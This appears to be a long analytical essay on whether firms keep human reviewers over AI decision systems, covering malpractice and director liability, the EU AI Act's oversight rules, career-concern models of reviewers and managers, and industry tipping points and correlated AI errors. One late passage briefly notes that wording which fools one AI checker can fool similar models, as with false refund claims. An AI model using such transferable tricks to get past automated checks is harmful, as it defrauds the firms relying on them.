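They fear that with fewer doctors making diagnoses, new systems would have to learn mostly from the decisions of old ones. If a machine consistently misread some set of symptoms, the data might contain no better diagnosis to correct it with.

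The second step has the most history behind it, but a duty to use a machine doesn't require using it without a doctor. Keeping the doctor becomes a legal liability only if the machine does better alone than with a doctor checking it, which is a harder test than beating doctors who work unaided. Suppose the machine gets 40 diagnoses in 1,000 wrong. A doctor who corrects 10 of these but wrongly overrules 15 correct ones raises the number of errors to 45. If the doctor wrongly overrules only 5, the number falls to 35, and a hospital that drops the doctor removes a safeguard.

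Froomkin and colleagues recognise this, and for the last stage of their argument they assume that doctors have come to seem unnecessary or even harmful. They also point out that people and machines may make different kinds of mistakes. A machine that does better on average could still do worse for some group of patients, and a patient in that group could argue that a doctor would have caught the error.

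The third step fits the mock jurors' harsher view of a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had found. Fear of such a verdict gives doctors a reason to agree with the machine, but the saving in wages is what leads to their replacement. Froomkin and colleagues accept that economics could lead to much the same result even without the influence of malpractice law.

Equitable Growth, an economic research centre in Washington, published a comment objecting that doctors can't leave the process because they judge afterwards whether a diagnosis was correct. This is a good reason to expect hospitals to need some doctors, but those doctors could work as auditors who check diagnoses months after the patient went home. They would keep the data accurate but couldn't stop a wrong diagnosis in time.

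Froomkin and colleagues would change the standard of care to require both the machine and meaningful review by a doctor. A hospital could not then defend a machine-only process by pointing out that other hospitals use one, and a doctor who overruled the machine would only have to justify the decision in the ordinary way. Froomkin and colleagues also considered protecting doctors who overrule the machine unless they are grossly negligent, but thought this would encourage too many bad overrides. They admit that their proposal is expensive, and some patients might not be able to afford the care. "Meaningful" is also vague, and they would leave courts to decide what it requires.

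### Why managers seldom pay

In all these cases the main defendant is the organisation, because employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work and a victim can recover more money from the firm than from the manager. The manager who removed the reviewers might also be personally liable for taking part in the wrong, but the firm or its insurer would usually pay.

Shareholders can also sue directors and officers on the company's behalf over a decision that lost it money. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where judges apply the business judgment rule. Under this rule, judges don't second-guess a decision that turned out badly if the people who made it were reasonably informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A board that studied the error rates and then dropped human review to save money would probably not be held liable, even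 after a disaster. Evidence that competitors had done the same would help show that the board acted sensibly, so following common practice helps defendants more here than in a negligence case.

The duty to monitor covers what directors fail to do. It comes from a 1996 ruling about Caremark, a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious legal and safety problems to their attention, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith to hold directors liable, so carelessness isn't enough.

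Most claims that directors failed to monitor risk are unsuccessful. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed such claims against Citigroup's leaders, including Charles Prince, over subprime mortgages, because misjudging a business risk is different from ignoring illegal conduct. Claims are more likely to proceed when safety is central to the business and the board has no system for hearing about it. In 2019 Delaware courts let a case go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a deadly listeria outbreak. In 2021 they let another go ahead against Boeing's directors, after two crashes of its 737 MAX.

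These rulings don't require a person to check each automated decision. But reviewers are often how a firm learns that its system is going wrong, and a board that removes them without replacing them with another source of information comes closer to Blue Bell's position. Since a 2023 ruling about McDonald's, officers of Delaware companies have had a similar duty within their own areas, which brings the duty closer to the person who decides to remove review.

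Even when a claim succeeds, directors rarely pay it themselves. Delaware lets companies waive damages for directors' carelessness, and most claims that courts don't dismiss end in a settlement that insurers fund. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, all of it paid by insurers. In a 2006 study, Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases over 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid anything themselves. For most executives, then, the personal risk from a failure is damage to their careers.

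Insurers could change this by excluding AI-related claims from cover. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for directors' and officers' policies that applies to any use, development or deployment of AI. Delaware companies can't reimburse directors for a settlement in a suit brought on the company's own behalf, so a director with such a policy could have to pay it personally. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. These would leave the firm without cover for some claims by injured customers.

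The exclusions apply if a firm used AI, whether or not a person checked the result, so they give an executive no reason to keep reviewers. Insurers also worry most about failures that hit many firms at once, which boards are supposed to forgive. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not one supplier's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Shared failures might therefore be harder to insure.

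### Rules that require a person

Some laws require human oversight regardless of what competitors do. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which has separate rules for companies that supply high-risk systems and companies that use them. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants, but not most systems that issue refunds or write code.

Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and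 support.

A person doesn't have to approve each decision. For most high-risk systems, it may be enough for someone to monitor the results and be able to intervene. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Neither article mentions time, but a clerk with 29 seconds for each case would struggle to do what Article 14 describes, and a regulator could well decide that the clerk lacks the necessary support.

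None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The wording of Article 14 did not change, but the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amendments, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes a new power to limit the oversight requirements for some products where other EU law protects people equally well.

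The rules do not apply to systems already in use by the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly, but systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender therefore has a reason to install its system before December 2027, and perhaps to avoid improving it much afterwards.

EU data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. It allows exceptions, including for some contracts, but the person affected can then usually ask for a human to intervene. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional, not AI, to decide whether a health insurer can refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. The business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who knowingly break such laws, even if many competitors break them too.

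A firm can also bind itself by promising human review. In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota allowed patients to sue the insurer UnitedHealth for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and doctors would decide claims, but the patients allege that an algorithm decided them instead, which UnitedHealth denies. The next month a court in California let a similar case against Cigna proceed in part. ProPublica had reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that its system had marked for refusal. Neither ruling decided whether the patients were right, but other insurers' practices are mostly irrelevant in a contract case because the court is deciding what the insurer promised and whether it kept that promise.

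Professionals who sign their work can be personally responsible for checking it. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama publicly reprimanded three lawyers at the firm Butler Snow and removed them from a case after one of them put citations invented by ChatGPT into court filings. Another, the head of the practice group, had put his name to the filings without checking the citations. The judge did not punish the firm, because it had warned its lawyers about AI and had acted reasonably to prevent the mistake.

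## How career concerns can keep humans in the decision

Fear for their careers might lead people in a firm to keep a human checking a machine's decisions even where no law requires it. Those who think managers are too cautious can point to incentives at several levels of the firm. Reviewers overrule the machine to show that the firm still needs them, and their managers avoid changes that could fail while they are in charge. Executives may do what investors expect even when they know another choice is better. If these incentives are strong enough, firms may keep reviewers who add errors.

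### Overruling a machine to look skilled

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models an employee who forecasts with an algorithm's help and wants to seem skilled. An example is a reviewer who must predict whether a borrower will repay. The reviewer forms a private opinion, sees the algorithm's prediction and then gives a final answer. The employer sees both the prediction and the answer, and later learns whether the borrower repaid, but never learns the reviewer's private opinion. Half of reviewers are skilled, and each knows whether they are.

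Write $v_H$ for the chance that a skilled reviewer's own opinion is right, $v_L$ for the same chance for an unskilled reviewer, and $\alpha$ for the algorithm's accuracy. The model assumes

$$\tfrac{1}{2} < v_L < \alpha < v_H.$$

The algorithm is thus better than an unskilled reviewer but worse than a skilled one, so the firm does best if skilled reviewers trust their own judgment and unskilled ones repeat the algorithm's prediction. If the algorithm were better than both or worse than both, the firm could simply always use it or always ignore it.

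Weitzner proved that reviewers who care about their reputation won't behave this way:

1. Suppose they did. An unskilled reviewer would then never contradict the algorithm.
2. The employer would therefore conclude that anyone who contradicts it is skilled, even if the contradiction turns out to be wrong.
3. A reviewer who agreed with the algorithm would get less credit. The employer would put the chance that this reviewer is skilled at $v_H/(1+v_H)$ if the algorithm proved right and at $(1-v_H)/(2-v_H)$ if it proved wrong, and both are below 1.
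4. Every reviewer, skilled or not, would gain by contradicting the algorithm, so the efficient arrangement breaks down.

Without an algorithm, reviewers would give their honest opinion, because being right would be the only way to impress the employer. The algorithm gives them a second way, which is to disagree with it. This is the antiherding that Ottaviani and Sørensen described, with a machine in place of the manager who decides first.

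Weitzner instead derives an outcome in which unskilled reviewers overrule the algorithm just often enough that overruling it and following it are equally good for their reputation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that skilled reviewers are right 90 per cent of the time, unskilled ones 60 per cent and the algorithm 80 per cent. Weitzner's equations then imply that unskilled reviewers overrule the algorithm in about 55 per cent of the cases where they disagree with it. The employer puts the chance that a reviewer is skilled at 0.73 if the reviewer overruled the algorithm and was right, and at 0.54 if the reviewer followed it and was right. After a mistake, the figures are 0.31 for overruling and 0.13 for following. A mistake therefore does less harm to the reputation of a reviewer who overruled the algorithm than to that of one who followed it, whereas in Scharfstein and Stein's model a mistake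 does less harm when others make it too.

The firm pays for this in accuracy:

| Who makes the forecast | Share of forecasts that are right |
|---|---|
| Reviewers without the algorithm | 75% |
| The algorithm alone | 80% |
| Reviewers with the algorithm, protecting their reputations | 79.5% |
| Reviewers with the algorithm, using it efficiently | 85% |

Buying the algorithm improves the reviewers' forecasts by 4.5 percentage points instead of 10, so a firm that must keep its reviewers may decide the algorithm isn't worth its price. A firm that could dismiss them would do slightly better with the algorithm alone. Keeping people in the decision lowers accuracy more in Weitzner's own example. Skilled workers are right 62 per cent of the time, unskilled workers 55 per cent and the algorithm 60 per cent, but workers using the algorithm are right only 58.5 per cent of the time. They can do worse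 than the algorithm alone only when it is more accurate than the average worker.

Algorithm aversion grows as the algorithm becomes less certain. If its accuracy falls from 80 to 70 per cent in the loan example, unskilled reviewers overrule it in about 78 per cent of disagreements, although it is still more accurate than they are. Their chance of being right when they contradict it rises from 27 to 39 per cent, so they risk less by doing so. Weitzner says skilled reviewers also disagree more often with a weaker algorithm, which makes dissent look more like a sign of skill. In the model, this second reason matters only until the employer learns the outcome, because the employer's calculation then no longer depends on the algorithm's accuracy. Weitzner cites a study of radiologists who were less likely to follow an algorithm when they thought its forecast was uncertain.

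The obvious remedies have drawbacks. If only the reviewer could see the algorithm's prediction, nobody else could tell who had contradicted it, but the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output, and the employer would be tempted to look. A firm could also guarantee reviewers a fixed wage for years, which would remove their reason to show off, but that would appeal most to unskilled applicants.

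Weitzner notes that the problem is serious only when decisions are important and fairly rare, because otherwise the employer soon learns who is skilled. The model is therefore a better fit for a treasurer who forecasts a company's cash a few times a year than for a clerk who checks hundreds of refunds a day.

### Freelancers under observation

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) tested whether people use AI less when somebody important to their career can see them using it. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork. They sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bears, bicycles and clocks. After answering for each image, they saw an AI system's answer and could switch to it if it differed from theirs. Almog told them that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time.

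The job paid $10. Almog promised that 30 per cent of the freelancers would be offered the chance to repeat it for $20, and a human resources specialist would score them to help decide who. For a third of the freelancers, the specialist would see only how many final answers were right. For the rest, the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The freelancers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew the specialist had been told to judge how accurate each person would be at the same task with the same AI, so they had no obvious reason to avoid its help.

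| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers switched to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final answers that were right | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Freelancers who were more accurate than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

When their first answer differed from the AI's, freelancers switched to its answer 64 per cent of the time if switching was private and 56 per cent if it was visible. Observed freelancers spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate, and the freelancers were no better at choosing when to reject the AI's advice. When Almog simulated the unobserved freelancers rejecting a random 14 per cent of the advice they had accepted, their gains from the AI fell to almost exactly those of the observed group.

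Half of the observed freelancers were reassured that the specialist already knew about their good record on Upwork, but they avoided the AI just as much as the other half.

Their fear of disapproval seems to have been realistic. Almog later asked 93 returning freelancers to rate other people's results, and paid them more if the person they were matched with did well. On average, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. The penalty may be reasonable rather than prejudiced, because if two people are equally accurate, the one who used the AI less probably had better answers to begin with, and a rater might expect that person to do better next time.

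In the experiment, freelancers used the AI less when others could see whether they had followed it, but this explains only part of their reluctance. Observed freelancers were 8.6 percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, and unobserved ones were 5.9 points less accurate, so about two-thirds of the shortfall existed without observation. Overconfidence, or doubt about the AI's stated accuracy, may account for much of that two-thirds.

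The result also fits Weitzner's model less well than it first appears. Without help, none of the freelancers was more accurate than the AI, so none was skilled in Weitzner's sense. They seem to have worried about appearing unsure of themselves. Almog let each freelancer choose one strength to be praised in their public feedback. Only 12 per cent chose confidence in their own judgement, but the share rose to 26 per cent among those who expected the feedback to reveal whether they had used the AI more than average.

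People can behave in much the same way when no job is at stake. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) describes an experiment in which 220 people did a similar task online, then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus. The bonus depended only on accuracy and luck. Half knew that Almog would also use the call to compare their use of AI with the average. They switched to the AI's answer 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, who switched 44 per cent of the time, and they were less accurate (78.2 per cent against 80.9).

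Accuracy was 2.7 points lower, the same drop as on Upwork. The two experiments differed in their participants and pay, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that embarrassment alone could explain much of what the freelancers did. If so, giving reviewers secure jobs would not be enough to make them use an algorithm well.

Career concerns can also push people to use AI too much. In the model that accompanies the Upwork experiment, a worker switches to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own is below

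$$\tau = \kappa - \lambda,$$

where $\kappa$ is the AI's accuracy and $\lambda$ is the penalty that evaluators attach to using it. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time and $\lambda$ is 0.10, a worker who is 80 per cent sure keeps their own answer when they should switch. If a firm rewards staff for using AI, $\lambda$ is negative. At −0.05, a worker who is 88 per cent sure gives up a better answer for a worse one. Accuracy suffers either way. Reviewers therefore have this reason to assert their own judgement only while the people who evaluate them think less of those who lean on the machine.

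### Managers who leave things as they are

Managers decide whether to keep the human reviewers who can overrule individual decisions. Zwiebel showed that middling managers stay with the industry standard because the market can then judge them more accurately. This holds even when an innovation is at least as likely as the standard to reach any given level of results, so a dislike of risky results can't explain their caution.

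In this model, managers worry about being judged inaccurately because their pay falls abruptly when their performance looks bad enough, for example through dismissal. A manager who cared only about their average reputation would not worry, because inaccurate judgement would help them about as often as it hurt them. A generous severance agreement would reduce the loss from dismissal and should make managers bolder.

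Investors can discourage change more directly. Brandenburger and Polak (1996) showed in *When Managers Cover Their Posteriors* that managers who care about today's share price may do what investors think is right, even when their own information is better. Suppose investors think there is a 60 per cent chance that keeping reviewers is the right policy. An executive then runs a pilot study that gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time, and it favours dropping them. Dropping the reviewers is now about 61 per cent likely to be right, so an owner who never planned to sell would drop them.

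Suppose investors believe that the executive will follow the pilot, whose result they can't see. If the firm keeps its reviewers, investors infer that the pilot supported keeping them and think the firm is 78 per cent likely to have chosen well. If the firm drops its reviewers, investors think it is only 61 per cent likely to have chosen well. The share price is therefore higher if the executive keeps the reviewers, whatever the pilot's result. Investors can work this out too, and then they can't infer anything about the pilot from the firm's choice.

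Brandenburger and Polak found that the market's prejudice can persist no matter how many informed firms face the same decision. Concern for the share price also wastes more information than informational herding does, in which the first few firms at least act on what they know.

Career concerns don't always make executives cautious, however. If investors thought that reviewers were a waste of money, the same executive would dismiss them even if the pilot's results favoured keeping them. Other audiences can have a similar effect. In an experiment described in *Do the Right Thing*, staff at several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Those who felt accountable to others sometimes emphasised the information those people would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

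Stratton (2026) argues in *A Theory of Managerial Conservatism Arising From Private Information About Job Performance* that middle managers have a more consistent reason to be careful. Only their current employer can see how well they do. It cuts a manager's pay or lets them go if they do badly, but needs to offer only a small raise if they do well, because no competitor knows enough to bid for them. Suppose a project is equally likely to raise or lower a manager's expected value to the firm by 20 units, and the manager can bargain for a quarter of any increase. The manager gains 5 units if the project succeeds and loses 20 if it fails, an average loss of 7.5, even though the firm breaks even on average.

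Stratton's managers may refuse such a project even if they don't dislike risk. They prefer to keep the status quo, to choose what other managers choose, and to work on things for which credit or blame is hard to assign. The head of a claims department is in a similar position. Other employers may never hear that the department saved money by dropping its reviewers, and if the department head is fired because errors rise, they will have to look for work without proof of any earlier success.

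### Caution when jobs are safe

All these explanations assume that managers have something to fear. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) found that managers became more passive when they had less to fear. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, which protected managers who might have lost their jobs in a takeover. Each law covered firms incorporated in that state, wherever their plants were, so they could compare plants in the same place. For example, one New York plant might belong to a firm incorporated in Delaware, which had passed such a law, and another to a firm incorporated in California, which had not.

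At the protected firms, wages rose by about 1 per cent for production workers and about 4 per cent for white-collar staff. Managers closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, so the firms' overall size did not change. Productivity and the return on capital fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that managers whom nobody disciplines may prefer a quiet life, avoiding hard decisions and perhaps paying staff more to avoid conflict.

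An executive could keep a team of reviewers for the same reason, to avoid an unpleasant month of dismissals and a new process to supervise. From outside, this would look just like fear. But greater job security should make an executive who keeps reviewers out of fear more willing to dismiss them, and one who keeps them for comfort less willing.

Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues support the explanation based on fear, arguing that job insecurity makes employees more likely to choose defensively. Both findings can be true, because takeover laws affect top managers' willingness to open and close plants, whereas Marx-Fleck and colleagues write about employees in general. But a board that wants to end needless caution has to know which kind it faces.

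Caution can also be good business, so an executive who turns down an apparently profitable plan to drop reviewers may be protecting the firm and not their own career. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, considers a firm that would be made worse off by most innovations and can estimate the value of each only roughly. Suppose projects to remove review lose a firm 10 units on average, and the firm should give equal weight to that average and to its estimate for a particular project. A project that seems to gain 5 units will then lose 2.5 on average, and the firm is right to reject it. The more successful a firm already is, the better an innovation has to look to be worth adopting.

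### Asking managers about defensive decisions

The same choice can be prudent or defensive, and the simplest way to find out which is to ask the people who made it. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty per cent reported at least one such decision, and 17 per cent said that at least half of the ten were defensive.

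Artinger and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because people may not like to admit to defensive decisions, and senior managers who expected embarrassing answers may not have passed the survey on to their staff. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that tried to learn from failures than in teams that looked for someone to blame. Artinger and colleagues also mention a survey in which 93 per cent of American doctors said they practised some form of defensive medicine, such as ordering scans that patients didn't need. A needless scan closely resembles needless human review, since both add a check mainly so that nobody can complain later that it was missing.

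*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 315 managers responded to hypothetical situations. They made defensive choices more often when the situation combined a team where speaking up was unsafe with a leader who wasn't open or sincere. A first estimate of the opportunities lost through defensive decisions was 10.8 per cent of the organisation's annual revenue. According to UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025), these managers also worked for a German public administration. Neither study therefore shows how managers behave when they have competitors to copy or fall behind.

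The surveys are also weaker evidence for excess caution than they seem. Artinger and colleagues point out that a defensive decision can be reckless, as when a manager buys an overvalued investment because everybody else is buying it. An executive who removed human reviewers against their own judgement because every competitor had done so would also be making a defensive decision. The figure of 2.5 defensive decisions out of ten shows that self-protection is common, but not whether it leads to too much human review or too little.

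### What reviewers want and what executives want

Reviewers and executives both want to look capable. A reviewer can do so by catching what the machine missed, but only while the post exists. An executive who abolishes the post may look decisive and can point to the wages saved. Stratton notes that many senior managers receive share options, but middle managers rarely do because they have too little influence on the share price. An option gains value when the share price rises but can't be worth less than zero, so an executive with options benefits from the savings without bearing the full loss from a disaster.

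The reviewers' behaviour can strengthen the executive's case for removing them. In the loan example, reviewers who overrule the algorithm to look indispensable end up slightly less accurate than the algorithm alone. The gap was much larger in Almog's experiment, where the reviewers were 76.4 per cent accurate and the algorithm 85 per cent. An executive who sees such figures can drop the reviewers and report that accuracy improved. Weitzner therefore expects firms either to adopt algorithms more slowly or to employ people for fewer tasks. Career concerns would preserve human review in the first case and help to end it in the second.

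Middle managers, such as a head of operations, make many of the decisions about review. Their behavior may depend on who hears about the savings. If only the employer knows, Stratton's argument applies and the manager has little to gain. If the firm announces the savings, other employers may bid for the manager, who then loses most of the reason to be cautious.

Reviewers won't always resist the machine. Weitzner cites a study in which patients thought less of doctors who relied on a computer's recommendation, but in the malpractice experiments people blamed doctors more for rejecting an AI system's advice. The patients were judging skill, while the people in the experiments were judging doctors whose decisions had already done harm. Almog mentions research by Albright suggesting that an algorithm's recommendation may protect judges' reputations when they make a visible mistake. Reviewers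 whose manager watches their daily performance may therefore overrule the machine too often, while those who mainly fear an investigation may agree with it too often. A firm might have both problems if it tracks how often reviewers change decisions and punishes them when a change goes wrong.

Even where caution saves reviewers' jobs, it may not make decisions safer. Almog cites a study by Angelova and colleagues of bail hearings, in which 90 per cent of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled it. A defensive executive also has little reason to give reviewers enough time, because their main role is to take the blame.

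However, average accuracy is a poor guide when some mistakes are much worse than others. In Almog's task every wrong answer counted the same, but in lending one bad approval can cost far more than one needless refusal. Suppose a team of reviewers wrongly overrules the system 40 times for every severe error it catches. If a severe error costs $100,000 and a wrong overruling costs $1,000, the team saves the firm $60,000, before wages, per severe error caught, even though it makes decisions less accurate on average. If the team wrongly overruled the system 200 times per severe error caught, it would instead lose the firm $100,000. An executive who fears blame for removing the check has reason to keep either team, and one who wants to look bold has reason to dismiss either.

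## What tips an industry from keeping oversight to removing it

The same fear for their career can lead an executive to keep human reviewers while every competitor has them and to dismiss them once most competitors have dismissed theirs. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen and helps show what an industry's choice depends on.

### A tipping point at 58 per cent

Let $k$ be the share of an executive's peers that have removed human review. An executive who removes it gains $0.5 + k$ units a year. The 0.5 is credit for the savings. The rest is relief from pressure, because an executive who still pays reviewers looks worse as more peers cut their costs. Removing review also adds 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a severe failure. That failure sets the executive's career back by 100 units if no peer has removed review, but by only 20 if all of them have:

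$$\text{net gain} = (0.5 + k) - 0.02\,(100 - 80k) = 2.6k - 1.5.$$

An executive who removes review loses 1.5 units a year if no peer has removed it and gains 1.1 units if every peer has. The executive breaks even when $k$, the share of peers that have removed review, is about 0.58. If half the firms have removed it, their executives would do better to bring it back, and each firm that does so gives the others more reason to follow, until every firm has review. If 65 per cent have removed it, the same process runs in the other direction, and the remaining firms remove review until none has it.

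Two industries could therefore use the same system, with the same risk and equally anxious managers, and settle at opposite extremes because they started from different points. Someone who studied only one of them might conclude that career concerns make managers timid or that they make managers reckless, depending on which industry it was.

Removal is also hard to undo. Once no firm has reviewers, about 42 per cent of firms would have to bring them back before the rest had a reason to follow. Even news of a disaster might not be enough to reverse it. If the news convinced managers that the yearly chance of failure was 5 per cent instead of 2, an industry that still had reviewers would keep them, but an executive whose peers had all removed review would still gain half a unit by doing without it. Executives would do better to keep reviewers whatever their peers did only if managers put the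 chance above 7.5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, a law that made about 42 per cent of firms keep their reviewers would give the others a reason to keep theirs.

### Forgiveness, cost pressure and trust in the system

The tipping point depends on how likely managers think a failure is, and on how much lighter the penalty for one is when peers work the same way. The table gives the share of peers that must have removed review before an executive is better off doing the same.

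| Yearly chance of failure | Failure always costs 100 | Cost falls to 60 when all peers have removed review | Cost falls to 20 when all peers have removed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 2% | Never tips | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| 5% | Never tips | Never tips | 0.90 |

At a 2 per cent chance of failure, whether the industry can tip depends on forgiveness. Without it, an executive whose peers have all removed review gains 1.5 units from following them but expects to lose 2. With moderate forgiveness, the industry tips only after five-sixths of firms have removed review. The penalties implied by Jenter and Kanaan's dismissal figures, 100 for failing alone and 56 for failing alongside peers, give a similar threshold of about four-fifths.

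If managers believe the chance is only 0.5 per cent, the expected penalty without any forgiveness is half a unit, which the credit for the savings already offsets. Removing review is then in a manager's interest as soon as one peer has done so. Trust in the system and pressure on costs are enough to explain why the whole industry follows, even without shared blame.

This makes herding for cover hard to recognise from outside. An industry tips at 50 per cent if its managers expect no forgiveness and put the chance of failure at 1 per cent, and at 58 per cent if they expect strong forgiveness and put the chance at 2 per cent. In both cases, firms would remove oversight slowly at first and then in a rush.

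Forgiveness also has little effect without pressure on costs. If the gain from removing review stayed at 0.5 however many peers had removed it, even strong forgiveness would not tip the industry until 94 per cent of firms had done so.

Real executives also differ, so no single percentage applies to a whole industry. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) builds on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 work showing that a crowd's behaviour depends on how its members' thresholds are spread. Suppose one of ten lenders will drop review whatever the others do, a second will do so once one lender has, a third once two have, and so on up to nine. All ten end up without reviewers. If the second lender waits for two others instead of one, only the first ever drops review, although the average threshold has barely changed.

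### From common practice to common failure

The penalty in this model falls as more peers adopt the same practice, whether or not they fail too. A stricter board may reduce the penalty only if those peers have suffered the same failure. Let $c$ be the chance that a failure at the executive's firm also hits every peer without reviewers. The average penalty is then $100 - 80ck$. If the firms use separate systems, each of which fails in 2 per cent of years, $c$ is about 0.02 and the industry never tips, because tipping requires $c$ to be above about 0.31.

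The most obvious cause is that the firms bought the same system. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a crop so uniform that one disease can destroy it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can make decisions worse even without a failure that hits everyone at once.

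In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. Human evaluators make independent mistakes, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0. A human ranks the best one first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 per cent of the time. Under the Mallows model, a standard way to describe ranking errors, the person a firm hires is worth this much on average:

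| | Rival uses a human | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a human | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would do better if both used humans. When both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, along with any mistake in the ranking, whereas a human evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh.

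The loss in this example is tiny. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) examined how large the loss can get, which Kleinberg and Raghavan had left open, and concluded that monoculture is "not that bad". The example also has no tipping point. A rival's adoption makes the algorithm less attractive, cutting its advantage over a human from nearly two points to less than half a point. The firms converge because the algorithm is better for each of them, and career concerns play no part. The result holds only when firms compete for the same people, as employers and lenders do but a refunds department doesn't.

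How often different systems make the same mistake matters more to an executive who hopes that, if their firm fails, others will fail too. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research by Bommasani and colleagues on systems that share components, such as an underlying model, and so tend to reject the same people. Firms that buy from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

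Software shows the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent errors.

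*Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as they become more capable. If so, progress in AI could lower the tipping point in two ways: managers would think failure less likely, and firms would be more likely to fail together.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how surprising this agreement is depends on what it is compared with. Suppose two systems each get 10 per cent of loan decisions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 1 per cent of cases. Now suppose a fifth of applications are hard, and each system gets half of those wrong and the rest right. Both are then wrong in 5 per cent of cases, even if their errors on the hard applications are unrelated. A researcher who allowed for difficulty would find no monoculture here, but the lenders would still share five times as many mistakes as they would if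 all errors were independent.

Shared mistakes also make it less effective to replace human reviewers with a second AI system that checks the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it. Attackers can exploit the resemblance too, because a trick that fools one model often fools others with a similar structure. A fraudster who finds wording that gets a false refund claim past one shop's system could try it at every other shop.

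An executive who expects to be forgiven only for failures that peers share has a reason to make shared failures more likely. If most peers have bought the market leader's system, the executive can best do this by buying it too, even if a smaller supplier's system is slightly safer.

### One faulty update and three airlines

A shared fault doesn't guarantee that firms will suffer equally. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. The fault had nothing to do with AI, but it hit American Airlines, United and Delta at the same time and came from the same supplier. An executive who relies on competitors failing too would hope for this kind of fault.

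According to Travel Weekly's *Why the CrowdStrike crash hit Delta harder*, American had largely recovered by that evening and United needed three days. Delta needed five and cancelled about 7,000 flights. Fortune (2024) reported that on the Monday after the outage, Delta cancelled 1,160 flights, while United, JetBlue and American together cancelled fewer than 200. Delta put the cost at about $500 million. Schlangenstein (2024) reported that Delta expected to lose $380 million in revenue, mainly through refunds and compensation.

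The comparison immediately affected how officials treated the airlines. Within days, the US transportation secretary announced an investigation of Delta. The government opened it after other major carriers had resumed normal operations much faster (Shepardson, 2026, *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*). Because the airlines had shared the same fault, regulators could readily judge Delta against the other carriers' recovery.

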